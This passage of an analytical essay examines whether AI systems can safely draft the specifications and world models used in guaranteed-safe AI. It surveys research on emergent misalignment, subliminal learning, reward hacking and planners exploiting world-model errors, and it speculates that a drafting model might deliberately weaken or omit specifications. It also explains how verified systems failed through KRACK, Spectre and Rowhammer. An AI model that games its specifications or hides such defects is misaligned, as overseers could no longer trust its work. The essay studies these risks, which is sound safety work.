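A specification also stays fixed after approval, so a language model that drafts it can influence its content only during drafting. If the model instead supervised the controller, a clever user might talk it into a bad judgement.

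The benefit shrinks if drafting continues indefinitely. Ammann wants teams of people and AI agents to keep updating models and specifications as they learn more, and each update gives an AI model's tendencies another chance to affect the result. A change to the world model can also alter what "DoNothing" means while the formula stays the same. A mistake that stays in the specification affects every controller that engineers certify against it.

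Another reply is that a specification doesn't have to encode everything people value, as long as it rules out what they could not accept. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. If a drafting model makes such a specification too strict, the system becomes less useful but no less safe. For example, adding a harmless sequence to a list of pathogens that may not be synthesized only inconveniences a few biologists. This reasoning fails when caution towards some people puts others at risk. A lower maximum water level in the tank protects the street but endangers the upper town, so no limit is the cautious choice for everyone.

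A specification must also be more accurate when it constrains a stronger controller, which will find more of the gaps it leaves. This creates a problem for the proposal to leave drafting to models of roughly human level while much stronger systems search for proofs and act as controllers. Limiting the ability of the drafting models, which the first thesis describes as "copilots" working under human experts, may make the specification less accurate. The limit does reduce the risk of deliberate omission, because a weaker model is less able to plan an omission that its reviewers would miss, but it does little about bias, which doesn't require much ability.

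The limit may not hold in practice either, now that ARIA has dropped its plan to fine-tune dedicated models. The drafting models would be systems that the leading companies trained for other purposes, with whatever tendencies that training gave them.

Developers could isolate a proof-searching system more easily than a drafting model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a proof searcher that interacts only with a theorem prover and has no knowledge beyond mathematics and computer science, which would limit any potential for seeking power. A drafting model can't be restricted this way because it needs knowledge of the hospitals, storms and farmers it writes about.

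If one model drafts specifications for a thousand towns, any bias it has reaches all of them. Human drafters have biases too, and every specification reflects somebody's values, but a town can question the engineer it hires, and the next town will probably hire someone else. The first thesis identified a substantial risk that specifications might not draw adequately on everyone they affect. In the gatekeeper workflow, stakeholder groups can correct the drafting model only on questions that somebody raises.

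### Narrow training with broad effects

The argument assumes that values can generalize in ways that developers neither intend nor notice. Most of the relevant evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers further train an existing model on a small, specialized set of examples.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers, some about harming people or taking over the world, to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the team trained models on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code presented as educational material. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent purpose of the code seems to have mattered.

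Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to replicate the result. They point out that the original rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences, collected three completions of each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They compared copies of a model trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of any fine-tuning.

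GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13 percentage points on the paper's benchmark and by 23 points on a test of deception. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code scored 3.1 points lower in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other than the copy trained on secure code. When completing a sentence about being betrayed by someone, the copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

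The misalignment usually appeared only after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task without measurable misalignment. They conclude that developers can avoid the effect by not overtraining.

Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about size might suggest that a roughly human-level drafting model would be small enough to escape emergent misalignment, but the training data matters as well. They report that Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on medical data. Afonin and colleagues produced rates of 2 to 17 per cent without any training, by placing medical and security examples in the prompt. This matters for drafting because a drafting model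 may read a large archive of documents before it writes.

Reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was for, is closer to the drafting problem. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training on harmless examples of reward hacking caused broader misalignment. The effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models. In ARIA's interview of November 2025, Dalrymple argued that a proof kernel gives feedback that is much harder to hack than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. That is true if someone else has fixed the statement to be proved. A model that also writes the statement can learn to weaken it, and Taylor's result is a reason to fear that the habit would spread beyond specifications.

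Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with two models out of twelve unless the kind of training data explains much of the difference. It also reports that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect far more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on response length. After matching lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

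There is better reason to worry about remedies that hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three mitigations that companies use in production lowered the rate of misalignment, but the misalignment that remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them benign. A developer might test a drafting model thoroughly, find nothing, and still get a bad draft when a request contained one of those contexts.

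Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after fine-tuning varied across questions. They could predict its level on a question from the activations that question produced in the model before fine-tuning. If this also holds for drafting specifications, developers might be able to predict which subjects need the closest review.

### Traits that pass through numbers

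Emergent misalignment comes from examples that a person could recognize as bad, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, does not need them. In one experiment, they prompted a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

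*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. LoRA freezes a model's original weights W₀ and learns a small correction, giving new weights W₀ + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α scales it. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the student picked up the teacher's preference for an animal most strongly at intermediate ranks, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained.

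The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Without fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when there was no system prompt. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an unstable channel. They could not examine OpenAI's models, where Cloud's team had reliably found it, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

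A formal specification is unlikely to pass on a model's traits through hidden statistical patterns. A proof checker treats "95" only as a number, even if that number correlates with the drafting model's preferences, and an audited formula has no weights for a hidden trait to alter. The risk arises earlier, when the drafting model is trained. If a company trains it on another model's text, some of that model's tendencies could get through even after the company removes everything that looks objectionable.

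### From misaligned answers to bad specifications

None of these experiments had a model draft a specification. They support the claim that training on a narrow task can change a model's judgements on unrelated subjects, at least in some large models and under some training conditions. They don't show that the change would appear in a formula the model wrote, or that a reviewer would miss it if it did. A default utility of 0.7 is harder to notice than a completion about guns, and these experiments did not test for anything so subtle.

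Still, insecure code and weak specifications are both technical work with an undisclosed defect. A company that fine-tuned a drafting model on existing specifications would include many defective ones, because even published benchmarks contain underspecified examples. Honest mistakes may do no harm, just as insecure code presented as educational did none. Training that rewarded weak specifications because their proofs succeeded would be more like training on the insecure code.

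To test inheritance directly, researchers could take two copies of a model and train one to discount the interests of some group, such as tenants. Both copies would then draft specifications from the same requests, including some that never mention tenants. Experts would review the drafts without knowing which copy wrote each one, and the researchers would count how many of the biased clauses and omissions the experts missed. The researchers could then check the same controllers against each approved specification and compare which controllers passed. This would separate two questions that the argument combines: whether the bias reaches the draft and whether review removes it.

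In May 2026, Ammann conceded that ARIA's leverage from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. Until someone runs such a test, that dependence matters far more for drafting than for proof search. A team that can't rely on its drafting model's judgement has to check every definition of "harmed" and "DoNothing" itself, and also consider the people the draft never mentions.

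## AI-built world models and where their predictions fail

A world model is easier to test than a specification because engineers can compare its predictions with what happens, whereas no measurement can settle whether a specification ought to protect the farmer under the drain. But all the engineers' evidence comes from states that somebody has already observed, and a capable controller may take the system into new ones.

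### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if successfully built. Several levels use causal models, which describe what influences what and can therefore predict the effects of untried actions. The right-hand column shows where each level still needs a learned system to be right in new cases.

| Level | Kind of world model | Where it relies on generalization |
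|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the design of the AI system contain hidden assumptions about the world | Everywhere |
| 1 | A black-box simulator, such as a neural network that predicts what happens next | In every prediction about a state unlike its training data |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models; people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed | In the theories it generates and their weights, above all where scientists have no model of their own |
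| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts audit in full | In the draft, except for errors that the experts catch |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | In any learned estimate of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nowhere |

Level 5 suits only a few properties. A program can keep a password secret whatever input it receives, but no controller can keep a water tank from overflowing in every possible world, because the inflow has no limit in some of them.

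At level 4, a sound abstraction is a coarser description that allows every change the detailed description allows. Suppose an abstract model of the tank records only whether the level is below 80, in the 80s, or at 90 and above. With the drain shut, a level of 82 stays in the 80s for the next minute, but a level of 87 can reach 92. A sound model must allow both outcomes, but a model fitted to records in which the level usually stayed in the 80s might allow only that outcome.

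A proof can rule out that mistake relative to the detailed model, so the abstraction needs no learned judgement. However, Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and they point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells as well as on physics. Someone has to measure or infer those facts. If an AI system infers them, the prediction again depends on how well the system generalizes.

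Engineers can mix levels in one system, such as a rigorous model of a car's brakes and a looser one of pedestrians. But for the large systems that most need AI drafting, the realistic choices are levels 2 and 3. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

### Keeping more than one theory

Neural networks often make confident mistakes because several patterns fit their training data and the networks rely too heavily on one of them. Skalse, who shared lead authorship of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" with Dalrymple, gives examples in online comments about the proposals. One network meant to tell types of military tank apart learned to tell night from day, and another meant to detect criminality learned to detect smiles. He thinks training five networks and comparing their answers does not help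 much in practice.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author, proposes keeping all the plausible theories and weighting them by the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a theory T after data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Here P(T) is the theory's probability before the data, and P(D | T) is the probability that the theory gave to the data.

Suppose two theories about the water tank's inflow are equally likely at first. Under the dry theory, the inflow never exceeds 5 units a minute. Under the storm theory, each year has a 1 in 10 chance of a storm that makes the tank overflow. Ten years then pass without such a storm. The probability of this record is 1 under the dry theory and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under the storm theory. The storm theory's probability is therefore now 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26 per cent.

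A learner that kept only the best-fitting theory would choose the dry one, and the safety proof would succeed. Under the weighted theories, the chance of an overflow next year is about 2.6 per cent, far above a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so the verifier would not issue a certificate. It would take 66 calm years for the chance to fall below the ceiling. This caution could keep many useful systems out of service until someone found better evidence than past weather records.

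Nobody can list every theory of a power grid and calculate its weight, so Bengio's approach trains a generative flow network, a neural network that generates each theory with a probability proportional to its weight. This puts the approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the resulting model passes further checks. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to get closer to the true weights as the network grows and trains for longer. They also suggest combining the network with sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the right answer as the number of samples increases.

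Real projects stop after a finite amount of training, possibly before the network has ever produced the storm theory. Sampling the network's theories would not reveal that this one is missing. A theory that starts with zero weight also stays at zero, regardless of the data.

The method doesn't need to find the one correct theory, though, because the guarantee requires only the predictions that the theories share, provided that the right theory, or one close enough to it, is among them. Skalse compares the problem to guessing the floor plan of a random building. Any particular plan is very unlikely to be right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, a thousand theories of a power grid might differ on nearly everything else and still all predict that a certain line will not overheat.

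### World models written as programs

Language models can also write a world model directly as a probabilistic program. For the tank, such a program might draw a random inflow between 0 and 5, add it to the level, subtract 8 if the drain is open, and repeat this for every minute. Dalrymple and colleagues think the program may be readable from the start, since language models learn to write code from human programmers. They suggest translating it into ordinary language and back to keep it readable. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with this approach.

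Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes how a robot could use such programs when it meets something new, such as a blocked corridor in a warehouse:

1. A language model reads the robot's instructions and first observations and drafts a formal specification of the task.
2. It writes a program in PRISM, a language for describing systems that change with given probabilities. The program is the world model.
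3. A model checker tests the program against the specification and reports counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program, and the robot derives a plan from it.
5. The robot carries out part of the plan, collects new observations and starts again.

This proposal includes no experiments. The model checker in step 3 compares the program only with the specification, so the program is not compared with the actual warehouse until step 5. Delgrange also suggests using the checker's verdicts as a reward for training the language model. That could teach it to write consistent programs, but it could also earn the reward by describing a warehouse in which nothing goes wrong.

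AI-built world models have had some success in small environments. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, writes a Python program to explain what an agent has seen. In grid-based games it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code. It also favors programs in which the agent can reach its goal, because optimism encourages exploration, whereas a world model for a safety proof should err toward pessimism.

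In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij and colleagues had language models write many small programs, each describing one regularity in a game, and combined them with learned weights. The resulting world models, built from a few observations, were good enough for planning in the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including on levels that were not in the data. In *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025), Yu and colleagues had a language model write planning domains, which list the possible actions with their conditions and effects. The model succeeded in a little over half of its attempts.

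A new level of a game has a different layout but the same rules, so these results show transfer to new arrangements of familiar parts. A power grid in an unprecedented heatwave, however, may behave in ways that none of the observations contained. The planning domains are also small enough for the researchers to know the right answer. Without a known answer, a user could not tell which half of the attempts had succeeded.

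### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model that predicts well may still have learned the wrong rules. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately, and the researchers asked whether it had also learned Newton's laws.

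Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had organized its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics should have needed little data, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. But this network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law, and different samples of solar systems produced different laws. They conclude that the network had learned heuristics for particular tasks.

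Kepler's laws describe the planets' paths accurately, but they don't predict how a planet would move if something pushed it. A gatekeeper has to predict the effects of interventions, because a controller's actions change the system it controls. A model's record of good predictions from passive observation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The experiment covers simulated orbits and a network far smaller than frontier models, so it doesn't show that larger systems must fail in the same way. It does suggest that programs are easier to check. If a language model writes a program containing a law of gravity, a physicist can compare that law with a textbook, whereas Vafa's team needed a special experiment to find out what their network had learned.

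Training can also discard information that matters for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that two situations may look identical for predicting reward but differ in something that a safe choice depends on. MuZero, a game-playing system, is designed to learn only what it needs to plan. A delivery robot's model built on that principle could predict delivery times very well but not represent the people in the corridor, if they had rarely affected those times.

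### How planners find a model's errors

A planner is a program that searches for the plan with the best predicted result. If the world model wrongly predicts excellent results for some dangerous plans, the search will tend to select them, a problem researchers call model exploitation. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the planner selects for the best predictions and some of those come from the model's mistakes.

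Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a rarely visited shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the world model predicts no collision there because its data contain no forklifts.

Suppose the robot can choose among 10,000 routes and the world model is right about 9,990 of them. The other ten go through the forklift bay, and the model wrongly classifies them as safe. If engineers test the model on random routes, they will find it right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But those ten routes are also the fastest, because they don't go around the bay. A planner that picks the fastest route the model classifies as safe will choose one of them every time.

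A proof does not help here, because the verifier would correctly prove that the route is free of collisions in the model. It would reject any plan whose danger the model can represent, so the only dangerous plans left are those that the model gets wrong. In the three conditions for safety, both R (the behaviours that the real system can show) and M (those that the model allows) depend on the controller. R ⊆ M may therefore hold for every controller that engineers have tried but fail for the one that the search selects.

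Skalse acknowledges the problem but defends the use of learned models. He argues that the rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, so a learned model of the rules can be accurate in positions that would confuse a learned player. Engineers could estimate how often the model of the rules is wrong, then prove that, under that model, a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. He thinks this would be much stronger evidence than having people play against the program and look for weaknesses. But the model would still have some errors, and he adds that the chess program "might be targeting these errors".

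His comparison is persuasive for chess, where the same few rules apply in every position. It is less persuasive for a warehouse where the forklifts stay in one bay, because a model can predict correctly in almost all of the warehouse without having learned anything about forklifts.

A controller can also begin exploiting a world model's errors during training. Reinforcement learning often takes place inside a world model because simulated experience is easy to generate, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a controller can retain biases from this experience even if it never uses the model again. If engineers trained a gatekeeper's controller in the same world model that the verifier used, the controller would have had millions of attempts at finding the model's errors before the proof began.

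### What an error rate can support

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues turns a model's error rate of ε per step into a guarantee over n steps. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. For a tank with one step a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has been right at every step so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these lower bounds over n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the model is right throughout, in which case the real system has followed the model and the proof applies.

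This guarantee depends on the words "given that". If engineers know only that the error rate at each step, averaged over all runs, is at most ε, errors at different steps might fall in different runs, and up to a fraction nε of the runs could contain one. The guarantee then drops to 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, that is still 0.90 for 100 steps but zero for 1,000.

Even the better bound requires a very accurate model. For a tank with one step a minute to stay within a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 over a year, ε would have to be about 2 in 10 billion. If engineers relied only on observation, they would need roughly 30,000 years without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the model was this accurate. They have to get that confidence from understanding how the tank works. For example, if the inlet pipe is too narrow to carry more than 5 units a minute, engineers can learn more by measuring it than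 by reading centuries of records.

The ε in the bound must also describe the states that this controller reaches. Suppose that test journeys passed through the forklift bay once in 1,000 times and that the model was wrong on every one of those journeys. Its measured error rate is 0.001, and an engineer who put that number into the formula would calculate a 90 per cent guarantee for 100 journeys. But the planner takes the shortcut every time, so its error rate is 1 and the guarantee is zero. In general,

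ε(controller) ≤ C × ε(tests)

where C is the largest factor by which the controller visits any situation more often than the tests did. In this example C is 1,000. A stronger planner will usually have a larger C, because it is better at finding unusual situations with high predicted rewards. If it reaches a situation that the tests never included, C has no upper limit and the test results support nothing.

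Engineers could test the model on the states that the controller visits, but gathering that data means either running the controller before it has a certificate or trusting a simulator. If they then correct the model and retrain the controller, the retrained controller may visit different states.

Delgrange describes a more cautious method called safe policy improvement. It keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new controller only if it would do at least as well as the old one under all of them. Because there is little data on the forklift bay, some of these models would include traffic there, and the method would reject the shortcut. But existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to complex environments. Delgrange would have the verifier mark routes like this shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

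Shorter certificates also help, because n is smaller. But hourly certificates based on the same wrong model repeat the mistake unless somebody checks the model in between.

### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the best available models of the physical world are rough approximations. For example, engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

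Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most are also the hardest to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, he argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated an unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

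Biologists also don't yet know enough about the body, as Hatfield-Dodds pointed out in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, so an AI system modeling it would have to guess at what they haven't discovered.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, contains the most direct answer. A model can support a proof without being exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that all its statements are true. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Engineers therefore need only limits on the starting state, not complete data about it.

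The same reply applies this approach to viruses. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, scientists could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without having to simulate a body. If no pair would let the virus in, it is harmless. Because the model is conservative, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This greatly reduces the computation, but the reasoning still depends on the biological claim that the virus can do harm only by entering cells in this way. Dickson had already pointed out that dangerous DNA could also be inserted into a person's genome with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A learned model would probably have to predict many of the protein interactions too. Soundness is a more modest requirement than exactness, but it allows no errors that understate the danger, so a single missed interaction would make the guarantee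 false.

Human behaviour is harder to bound than that of proteins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model should list a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier should check all of them. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one person called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and another asked how anyone would build one of human psychology. A model of a chatbot's user that allows every possible reaction is sound, but some of those reactions are harmful, so no message could pass verification. A narrower model needs a theory of how people respond to messages, and that theory would again depend on the learned system's judgement.

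The co-author largely accepts this limit and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots. It fits areas that science understands well and where chaotic effects don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. A grid operator doesn't have to predict when one household will boil a kettle, because the combined demand of a million households is much steadier. The co-author concedes Dickson's point about chatbots that never misinform but rejects his conclusion that the approach can do little about serious threats. Secure power and water systems would leave an attacker with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe.

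Steve Omohundro, another co-author, also answered Dickson. He argued that engineers don't have to verify whatever systems happen to exist, since they can design new ones so that a proof is possible. He also denied that a proof about the future requires a simulation of it. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with displacement x and velocity v, has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

This quantity stays constant under Newton's laws if nothing else acts on the weight. Since the first term can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). An engineer who knows only an upper limit on the starting energy can therefore calculate a limit on how far the weight will ever move.

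The argument works because the spring has a simple conserved quantity and nothing pushes the weight. A gust of wind would break the second assumption. AI might be good at finding such a quantity for a power grid, and a proof checker can confirm the result within the model. That check would not reveal whether the model had left out an outside force such as wind.

Omohundro's other example was bridges. Engineers build them with justified confidence, using rules about materials and structures whose limits they know. He proposes writing these rules in Lean, so that an AI system could design a bridge and prove that the design follows them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade.

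The history of bridges also supports Dickson. Engineers trust their rules partly because they learned from bridges that collapsed, and an AI-written model for a new kind of system has no such record of failures to learn from. Omohundro's method would then prove that a design follows rules that nobody has tried.

Skalse adds that a world model needs to predict only what the specification mentions. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. For a specification such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer", he thinks a fairly simple model might be enough. This is a good argument for starting with narrow specifications, but it applies less to a specification like ARIA's ceiling on harm to any person, because almost any variable could matter.

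Dickson anticipated that proponents would look to AI for help. He granted that it would probably improve theorem proving, and AI systems have since proved open conjectures in Lean. But people have already spent millions of working hours modelling physics and biology, and he doubted that adding AI workers of human ability would transform the field. He expected major help with modelling to come only from superintelligent systems, if at all, and by then it would be too late. Omohundro agreed that timing was the biggest challenge. The co-author who wrote the longer reply is more optimistic and points to WorldCoder and AI coding assistants as signs that ordinary progress will be enough.

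Even that author doesn't want AI to take over world modelling completely, because people would then be exposed to the AI system's mistakes and possibly its scheming. The author prefers a set of narrow AI assistants that help human experts, who can audit every model. Skalse's chess example likewise assumes that the world model will not act against its users. He considers this assumption reasonable for a network trained only to predict, but less so for one trained to act as an agent or to imitate people, who may themselves scheme. Frontier language models that draft world models have usually been trained both to act as agents and to imitate people.

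## Verified systems that failed through effects their models left out

The water tank proof assumes that the drain opens as soon as the controller commands it to. Suppose the real valve takes three minutes to respond. If the controller reads a level of exactly 90, it commands the drain to open, but the water rises to 95 after one minute and 100 after two, and then the tank overflows. If the level is already close to 95 when the controller sends the command, the tank overflows little more than a minute later. The proof checker still accepts the proof because the model leaves out the valve's delay.

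The controller is easy to correct once engineers know about the valve's delay and include it in the model. Suppose the controller opens the drain when the reading reaches a threshold T. If the drain is shut during some minute, the reading three minutes before the start of that minute was below T. At most 4 × 5 = 20 units arrive between that reading and the end of the minute, so the level stays below T + 20. With T at 75 instead of 90, the level never exceeds 95.

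Real systems with valid proofs have had the same trouble, and the records show what each proof covered and what it left out.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to set up a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this four-way handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), other researchers had proved the encryption secure too, provided that a device never uses the same nonce twice with one key. A nonce is a number the device combines with the key to encrypt a single packet.

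For 14 years nobody found a weakness in the handshake. Then the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described the attack now known as KRACK:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key, sends the fourth message and starts to encrypt packets. It numbers the packets and uses the numbers as nonces.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point gets no reply, so it sends the third message again.
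3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts its numbering.
4. The next packets reuse nonces that the phone has already used with this key.

To encrypt a packet p, the phone computes a stream of bits k from the key and the nonce and sends c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ. If two packets use the same k, it cancels and c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, so an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other.

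Both proofs were correct. The handshake proof covers the secrecy of the key, which the attacker never learns. The encryption proof assumes that nonces never repeat, but the handshake could cause them to repeat, and nobody had proved anything about the handshake and the encryption together.

Vanhoef found the flaw while reading the code that implements the handshake in the operating system OpenBSD, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Manufacturers then patched their devices, but in 2018 Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed their own proposed countermeasures. In 2020 *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK and the first formal argument that the patched protocol is secure. Earlier proofs covered the standard piece by piece, partly because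 it is more than 3,000 pages long and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways.

### Hardware effects beneath seL4

The microkernel seL4 is among the most thoroughly verified programs in use. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that it has about 10,000 lines of C and a proof of about 480,000 lines that took 11 person-years. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification and that the kernel enforces its rules for which components may access what. They also proved that engineers can configure it so that one component learns nothing about another's data. A further proof covers the compiled program, so these guarantees don't depend on the compiler being correct.

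All of this assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes, but the model leaves out how long operations take. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this omission. A modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and executes them early. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret number s between 0 and 255 and then fetched entry s of a table. An attacker who times how long each of the 256 entries takes to load can identify s, because entry s loads faster than the others. In a model that records only registers and memory, the discarded instructions leave no trace, so the proof that no data leaks is valid for that model even though data can leak on the real chip.

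A proof that no component can alter another's memory relies on an even more basic assumption, that memory changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, violates this assumption. Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a cell and renew the charges many times a second. If a program reads one row of cells many thousands of times between renewals, neighbouring rows can lose charge, and some of their bits flip. The program can then change memory it has no permission to write, using only permitted reads of its own memory. In 2015 researchers at Google used the effect to gain control of a Linux computer.

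Repairs for both problems lie mostly outside the original proofs. Researchers on the seL4 project developed time protection, which clears or divides up the shared parts of the processor when the kernel switches between components. It works only if the processor offers a way to clear those parts. Memory chip makers added circuits that refresh threatened rows early, but later attacks got past some of these circuits.

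The developers of seL4 had stated openly that their proofs assume correct hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model makes assumptions explicit, and this one was. But assuming that memory works correctly excludes many physical effects without naming them, and reading that assumption would not have led anyone to Rowhammer.

### Faults next to the verified code

Xavier Leroy proved that his C compiler, CompCert, translates programs into equivalent assembly code. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported that Csmith, his tool for testing compilers with randomly generated programs, had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in the front end, which first reads the program, and in the model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the front end.

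In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such faults in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading their code and testing them on unreliable networks and disks. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service can continue if one fails. The researchers found 16 bugs, 11 of which involved the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

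| System | What the verified code relied on | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | Part of a request arrived, and the server crashed |
| Verdi | Each request contains one command | A client could hide a second command in the text of the first, after which later requests got the wrong answers |
| Verdi | Saved data stays on the disk | The server erased its old snapshot before the new one was safe, and a crash in between lost data |
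| Verdi | Messages can be any length | A server that had fallen far behind stopped the leading server from answering clients |
| Chapar | The network delivers every message exactly once | A repeated message overwrote newer data, and a lost message left data out of date |

One of the eleven bugs came from verified code. A function that lists missing entries called itself once per entry, and when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory. The proof shows that the function returns the right list, but the model it uses has no limit on memory.

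Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet has code that recognizes repeated requests, so that a client who sends the same request twice does not, say, pay a bill twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the gap and didn't regard the feature as part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code saying so.

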